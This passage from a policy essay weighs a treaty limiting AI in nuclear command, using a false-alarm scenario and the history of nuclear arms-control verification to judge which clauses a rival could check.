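Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, have joined the treaty. After a week of threats between them, A's software reports that B has launched sixty missiles at A's silos. A's president has ten minutes to launch the missiles in those silos before they would be destroyed. In fact B has launched nothing, and the software has misread an unusual pattern of heat.

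If A had accepted the whole treaty, it could not depend on a decision this fast. But a state with many silos would resist the clause on decision time more than any other, so suppose A insisted on an exemption from it.

The warning comes only from satellites, because missiles that far away would still be below the horizon for A's radars. Officers cannot confirm the warning, so they send it on under the exception for unconfirmed warnings. The president sees that software made the assessment from one kind of sensor. The list of responses includes waiting, and no weapon will launch if the president does nothing.

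In the fourth minute, an officer calls B over the hotline and B replies that it has launched nothing, which it would say whether or not it had. The ban on interference makes it less likely that someone has planted false data, but the president cannot know whether everyone has obeyed it.

By the seventh minute, radar should have detected the missiles, but it shows none. Because A's two sensor systems share no software, this is strong evidence of a false alarm. The president has good reason to wait, and the treaty may well prevent a war in this case.

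It could still fail in several ways. The reviewers might have missed a component that both sensor systems share, so that the radar display repeats the satellites' error. Or B's missiles might seem to come from a submarine close to the coast, which would leave no time to wait for radar. The president might also have read in a briefing that morning that B was preparing a first strike, and a president who already expects an attack may decide that the radar has failed. If that briefing relied on an analyst's AI summary from several days earlier, the treaty's definition would not have covered the summary, and other officials might have dropped its label as they rewrote the text.

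If the president then orders a launch in the ninth minute, A has broken none of the clauses it accepted. A person gave the order, software chose no targets, and the warning was correctly labeled. With the missing hour, the president could have waited and seen that the supposed missiles never arrived.

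## How compliance could be checked

States would find it hard to check whether their rivals were obeying such a treaty. Missiles are large enough to count, but a launch program can fit on a memory stick, and engineers can copy it, alter it or hide it among other software. Outsiders can also learn little by watching tests. Foreign sensors could have tracked the two missiles launched in the November 1984 test of Perimeter, but specialists still disagree about whether a person had to approve the order.

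Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellite images can show a silo under construction but not software development. Inspectors would have to read the code that was actually running, and a government determined to cheat could disguise the code's purpose. Showing the code to a rival might also reveal how to attack the system.

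This is a strong argument about advisory software, but a treaty would also contain clauses about vehicles, equipment and people, and some of those clauses are much easier to check.

### What inspectors could see under the nuclear treaties

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspections became more intrusive over several decades. The SALT I agreements of 1972 capped American and Soviet missile launchers and missile defences. The Soviet Union rejected inspections because it feared espionage, so each side relied on "national technical means", mainly its own satellites. These could show how many silos and submarines there were, but not how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone.

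The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed on-site inspections. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Foreign monitors also lived beside a few missile factories and checked every load big enough to hold a banned missile, without entering the plants.

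Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia told each other where they based their long-range missiles and bombers, and each could inspect the other's bases up to eighteen times a year. The hosts opened a missile's nose cone but kept a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

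In all these cases, inspectors counted or measured physical objects. Fujimoto and Benz point out that trained experts can check such measurements against an objective standard, while no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

According to Baker, the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failure. The only allegation of serious secret cheating under the INF Treaty, START I and its successor New START came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. However, neither side is widely thought to have tried the worst violation, building far more weapons than the treaties allowed, so the systems were never tested against it.

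Inspections can fail when they mainly cover sites that governments declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them, and until the 1990s it mainly inspected declared sites. Iraq nearly built a bomb in secret, partly in buildings next to declared ones, and the agency learned of it only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. An inspector of command software would have the same problem, because the government under inspection would decide which computers to declare.

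### Why chips are easier to check than command software

Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI treaties, but he considers a different kind of rule, namely limits on training large models, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could track chips much as they track uranium, and a tamper-evident log on each chip could record what it had done. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) presents his study as a counterpoint to scepticism about verifying AI.

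Verification would be affordable. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022. Baker estimates that the work interrupted by chip inspections would cost about 0.006% of world output, roughly three times the figure for nuclear inspections. He also finds that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, which is a good reason to start with partial checks instead of waiting for complete ones.

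His methods would be much less useful for checking nuclear command, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a program that turns a warning into a launch order might not need any special chips.

A single computer connected to the missiles could be enough for an automatic launch, and random checks would be unlikely to find it unless inspectors examined most of the computers. If 100 of 1,000 computers broke a rule, inspectors who examined 22 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one computer broke the rule, they would have to examine 900 for the same chance.

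### Agreements with little or no verification

Some nuclear agreements have lasted without inspectors. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the first hotline. Neither needed to inspect the other's equipment, because regular test messages showed whether the line worked.

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents gave neither side a right to inspect the other's safeguards. Each already had good reason to prevent an accidental launch of its own missiles. The agreement's effect is hard to judge, since both governments might have improved their safeguards in the same ways without it.

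In 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. This promise resembled a rule about software, because a missile's target is data in a computer. Neither side could therefore check whether the other had complied, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The promise probably improved relations more than safety.

The 2002 Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads had no verification system of its own. Baker reports that American intelligence agencies did not expect to be able to confirm Russian compliance once an older treaty's inspections had ended. They thought Russia would probably comply anyway, because a larger arsenal was expensive.

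The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of relying on trust. It bans a whole class of weapons, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that it has no formal verification and that states have violated it. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

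Fujimoto and Benz write that decades of talks have failed to produce a verification system for that convention because many companies and laboratories do biological research, the necessary skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

The Soviet Union could hope to gain a military advantage by cheating on the biological weapons ban, but it had little to gain by neglecting its own safeguards against accidents. Whether states would follow an unverified rule on nuclear command may therefore depend on how much they could hope to gain by breaking it.

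A right to inspect is not always enough either. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that none has taken place.

### Which clauses a rival could observe

The table lists the main clauses that a treaty might contain, roughly from the easiest to observe to the hardest.

| Clause | What a rival could observe | What would stay hidden |
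|---|---|---|
| Hotline replies and incident notices | Whether a message arrives, and how quickly | Whether it is true |
| Limits on uncrewed nuclear vehicles | Tests, bases, launchers and the submarines that carry them | Whether the software can choose a target |
| More time to decide | Alert levels and large exercises | A secret plan to launch on warning |
| A human act for every launch | A demonstration at a launch centre or a weapon | Another route to the weapon |
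| Separation of warning from launch | Cables and equipment at the sites it may visit | A connection somewhere else |
| Two independent sensor systems | The satellites and radars | Software or data that they share |
| No interference with command systems | Intrusions into its own system that it detects | Intrusions it misses, and often who carried them out |
| Fail-safe reviews | The report that a government hands over | Faults that the report leaves out |
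| Limits on AI in warning and advice | Almost nothing | Which models the staff use, and how far leaders rely on them |

The table suggests a practical reason to limit how long an uncrewed nuclear vehicle can travel. Other states may be able to time a test flight, but they cannot read the guidance software to find out whether it selects targets.

Vague wording makes compliance in the lower rows of the table even harder to check. SIPRI notes that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. Without that definition, even an inspector with full access to a command centre would not know what counted as a violation.

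### Showing a rival that a person decides

Suppose state A wants to convince state B that no computer can launch A's missiles. A could invite B's inspectors to a launch centre and let them trace the circuit. If the launch signal has to cross a gap that closes only when two officers turn their keys, no software before the gap can send the signal across by itself. The inspectors could confirm this without reading any code.

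However, the inspectors would have seen only one of the routes by which a launch command can reach the missile. American crews in aircraft can launch silo-based missiles by radio if an attack has destroyed the underground launch centres, and Perimeter's command missiles bypass local crews. A could also install a motor to close the gap after the inspectors had left.

A could answer these doubts by putting the gap inside the missile, where every route ends, and letting B seal it. But someone would then have to visit each silo before a launch, which would take the missiles off alert, and few states with many silos would agree to that. The demonstration would suit submarines better, because submarines already need a crew to fire their missiles.

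B's officers could also watch A's staff handle a simulated attack. A could rehearse for the exercise and run different software in a war, but the observers could make this deception harder by changing the script without notice. For example, they could ask everyone at the consoles to do nothing and see whether a launch order went out anyway. To fool them, A would have to build a second system, test it and train people to use it, all without anyone revealing it. A could keep its real reaction times secret from B by running the exercise on an artificial clock.

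*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists exchanges of doctrine and joint data centres among possible confidence-building measures. Exchanging doctrine would at least require governments to write down what their officers must do.

A government can lie in such a document, but Baker argues that even false reports can help inspectors, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a large quantity of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping papers gave its purpose as acid filtration. If A declared that two named posts check every warning, a leaked manual or a defector could contradict that claim. B would still need to obtain that evidence, which is much harder in a closed state than in an open one.

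Joint data centres could help with false alarms by letting each side compare its readings with the other's. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to build one in Moscow but never opened it.

National bodies could examine systems that are closed to foreigners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes that several American defence bodies write a standard risk assessment for AI in nuclear command. It also proposes giving the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, so that officials consider AI risks when they decide how to modernise the arsenal.

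A rival has little reason to trust a review by officials who answer to the government under review. But national auditors sometimes publish embarrassing findings, as GAO did after the false warnings of 1980. China and Russia have no comparable record of public criticism of their nuclear forces, so if all three countries relied on national reviews, the United States would probably reveal more than it learned.

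Common test standards could reduce this imbalance. Perry World House notes that civilian standards for testing AI are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than a classified programme. Wehsener and colleagues consulted technical experts, who thought states could be open about such standards without revealing sensitive methods. The study's most ambitious option is a multilateral agreement on testing standards, with inspections to verify compliance.

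### Proving which software is running

A could also try to prove what a computer runs without showing the program to B. It would calculate a "fingerprint" of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and give the fingerprint to B. A secure chip in the command computer would later sign a statement that the running program had the same fingerprint.

Participants in the State Department study suggested a related method, zero-knowledge software review. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a state could prove that an approved program had produced a particular warning while keeping the sensor data secret.

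A matching fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the program, not that the program is safe or that no other computer can reach the weapons. B would have to trust a chip under A's control, and A would be unlikely to install one that B had made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that earlier zero-knowledge methods did not hide an AI model's architecture, which a military would probably want to keep secret.

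These problems are easier to manage for launch software than for warning models. A program that checks whether an order is authentic can be fairly small and rarely needs to change. The two governments could examine it together, because a well-designed authentication program stays secure even when an enemy knows how it works, as long as the keys stay secret. They could also choose chips at random from one batch and take some apart to look for tampering. The chips could store their signed statements for inspectors to collect later, so A would not have to connect its command system to a foreign network.

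Even a perfect proof would do little to show whether AI had influenced the advice a president receives. A state could prove that its official warning program was unchanged while an officer used an ordinary language model on another computer to prepare the president's briefing.

### Is an unverifiable ban worth having?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to reject letting AI make launch decisions because neither would have considered allowing it. It suggests that elected leaders would face a public outcry if they proposed such a system, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up consequential decisions. If this is right, a ban on AI launch decisions needs little verification, but it also has little effect on what states do.

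Baker assumes that, without good verification, states face either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game with little trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each side prefers to comply only if it expects the other to. Limits on missile numbers can work like this, because a state that secretly builds more missiles may threaten one that does not.

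A ban on machine launch is different because each side has a reason to obey it even if it suspects the other of cheating. If country B secretly automates its launch system, it runs a greater risk of starting a war by mistake. That endangers country A too, but A would not become safer by automating its own system. Fujimoto and Benz similarly suggest that countries may want their adversaries to keep humans in control, since the alternative could be more dangerous for everyone.

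There are two main exceptions. A leader might automate launch to frighten an opponent, but would have to reveal the violation to do so. A government might also build an automatic system in secret because it feared losing its leaders in a first strike, the same fear that led to Perimeter. An unverifiable ban would do least to stop such a government.

A treaty could still make cheating harder by giving engineers and officers a legal reason to refuse to work on an automatic launch system, or to warn someone about it. Many of them would have to take part. Baker counts whistleblowers and spies among the sources that have exposed secret nuclear work.

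Limits on AI for warning and advice look much more like a prisoner's dilemma. A state may believe that faster AI gives it an advantage whether or not its rival uses the same technology, and outsiders could not see it cheat. A strict ban on such software would mostly restrain the states that chose to comply. Governments would do better to agree on duties they want to meet for their own protection, such as keeping independent sensors and testing for shared faults.

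An unverifiable clause could also damage the rest of a treaty. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after years of argument over a missile, even though a missile can be measured. A government accused of hiding automated launch software could never prove that it had none. Negotiators could reduce this danger by putting the ban on machine launch in a separate agreement from any limits on vehicles, so that a dispute over software would not give a government an excuse to abandon verifiable limits.
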